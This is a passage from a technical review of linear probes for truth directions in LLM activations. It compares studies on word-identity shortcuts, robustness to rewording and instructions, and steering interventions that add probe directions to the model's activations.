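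Number comparisons support this interpretation. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Two number words should be associated about as strongly in either order, so $t_P$ has little match or mismatch to reflect. $t_P$ is therefore also an unlikely cause of the 13B probe's failure on *smaller_than*, if the older model treats comparisons the same way.

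Word identity explains much less. A cue based only on the slot word that had an AUROC of 0.079 on negated facts would need an AUROC of about 0.92 on the affirmative versions, far above what the text-only floors for *cities* and CounterFact suggest. Bürger and colleagues also fitted their directions with one topic left out. $t_P$ misclassified almost all of that topic's negated statements, although most of the slot words were new. They subtracted each topic's average before scoring, so a general shift between topics does not explain the result.

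As a control, Bao and colleagues trained probes on statements about animal classes using a Llama-3.1-8B model with random weights. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Some information about word identity should pass through random layers, so a strong word cue might have raised these scores. The control is weak, though, because the test set had only about 50 statements and random attention may carry little information about the slot word to the full stop.

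### Rewording, instructions and harder tasks

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* examines whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording becomes unusual. The researchers added typos and punctuation noise, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was. Linear and nonlinear probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False dataset, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered AUROC more than expected from its small effect on perplexity. AUROC declined in all four model families, but much more steeply in Llama 3.1 70B than in Gemma-3 4B.

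The researchers trained and tested each probe on the same reworded data, so a probe could relearn any word cue, and the experiment did not test transfer. Changing the word order doesn't change the word counts, so the slot words remained as informative as before. The loss of accuracy suggests that the original probes relied on more than those counts, but it could also mean that the slot word had become harder to read from the last token. This second explanation is especially plausible for typos that break a word into unusual pieces.

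Negation did not change the nonlinear probe's AUROC, and the study concludes that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found come from the trained probe rather than the model's representations. The two-direction model leads to the same conclusion, since negated statements have their own truth direction, $t_G-t_P$. But a probe retrained on negated statements could also learn the reversed word frequencies, so the unchanged AUROC is not evidence against the token-identity shortcut.

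Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on bare statements and tested them on the same kinds of statement after the question "Is the following correct?", using activations at the colon after "Answer". For *cities* and *neg_cities*, the AUROC dropped sharply at certain layers. The directions fitted with and without the question were nearly at right angles, although the slot words and labels were the same. A high score in one format therefore does not establish that the direction works in others.

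Their arithmetic results are more informative about word cues. A probe trained on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", which contain no city or country names, reached an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 on *cities*, *neg_cities* and conjunctions of city statements. The average was 1.0 when both training and test prompts included an instruction to judge correctness. An average of 0.96 means the probe scored at least 0.88 on *neg_cities*, even if the other two scores were perfect, and a probe for probability or association should do badly on that dataset.

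In the same study, probes trained on *cities* transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal, but a probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. The probes that transferred poorly scored close to chance, so their results do not suggest a reversed word cue. The longer lists may depend on a separate signal for the count. Ying and colleagues similarly propose that truth directions range from general ones to ones that apply only to certain kinds of truth.

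### Adding the probe's direction to the activations

A probe can be accurate on new data even if the model does not use the probe's direction. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark gave the model prompts containing two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled translation from *sp_en_trans*. They added the direction to the activations at the last word and full stop of the unlabelled statement, then measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" in the model's output.

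Let $D_T$ and $D_F$ be the average of this difference for true and false statements, and let $D_F^{*}$ be its average for false statements after adding the direction. The normalised effect is

$$E_{F\to T}=\frac{D_F^{*}-D_F}{D_T-D_F}.$$

Suppose the average is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then $1.1/1.4\approx0.79$. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones. Marks and Tegmark also ran the opposite test, subtracting the direction from true statements and normalising in the same way.

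| Training data | Probe | 13B: false→true | 13B: true→false | 70B: false→true | 70B: true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cities* | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| *cities* | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| *cities* + *neg_cities* | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| *larger_than* | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| *larger_than* + *smaller_than* | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
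| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from *cities* has a much larger effect than the one from logistic regression, although the two probes classify the translations about equally well. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the model's output depends more on mass-mean directions. Part of the gap may come from the lengths of the added vectors. They scaled each direction so that it moves the probe's output from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. Write $\delta=\mu^+-\mu^-$. For a linear probe with weights $w$, this scaling gives

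$$\theta=\frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The added vector is the part of $\delta$ that lies along the probe direction $w$. For the mass-mean probe, this is the whole of $\delta$, and for any other direction it is shorter. If the logistic regression direction is 60 degrees from $\delta$, for example, the added vector is half as long. Adding vectors of equal length along both directions would separate the effect of direction from the effect of length.

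The vector's length may also explain why adding *smaller_than* lowered the effect in the 13B model while raising classification accuracy on the translations. In that model, the two datasets separate in nearly opposite directions, so averaging those directions gives a short vector. Marks and Tegmark found the drop in effect surprising. Length cannot be the only factor, because the effect rose when they added *neg_cities* to *cities*.

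The large effects of the *cities* direction are hard to attribute to country names, because a push towards "China" should not make a model accept a wrong Spanish translation. But the probe may still rely partly on the shortcut. Suppose the direction is $\delta=t+r$, where $t$ affects the model's judgement and $r$ reflects country frequencies. Adding $\delta$ to a translation still adds all of $t$, so the intervention can succeed even if $r$ contributes substantially to the probe's scores on *cities*.

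### The direction from likely and unlikely text

The last two rows of the table come from a dataset with no truth labels. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The mass-mean direction between these two groups had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. The 0.70 effect is close to the 0.77 for the direction trained on true and false statements about cities.

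If a direction trained on the likelihood of text can make the model accept false translations, passing this test does not show that a direction represents truth. The test data makes the problem worse because truth and log probability are very strongly correlated on *sp_en_trans*, so making a wrong translation look likely could have the same effect on the answer as making it look true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this correlation may explain the likelihood direction's effect, but they list the strength of that effect as an open question.

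The direction may also make the model more likely to answer "TRUE" regardless of the statement. Adding it would then raise the probability of "TRUE" for false statements, and subtracting it would lower that probability for true ones. Both effects would be large even if the direction contained no information about the statement.

The classification results distinguish truth from likelihood more clearly. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text do well on *sp_en_trans*, but score below chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable. Probes trained on *cities* and *neg_cities* do well on negated translations, even though the true ones tend to be less probable. Repeating the intervention on *neg_sp_en_trans* would test whether the model's own answers show the same difference. Adding a truth direction should still make the model treat false statements as true, whereas adding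 a likelihood direction should make the named translation seem more fitting and so make the model more confident that the negated statement is false.
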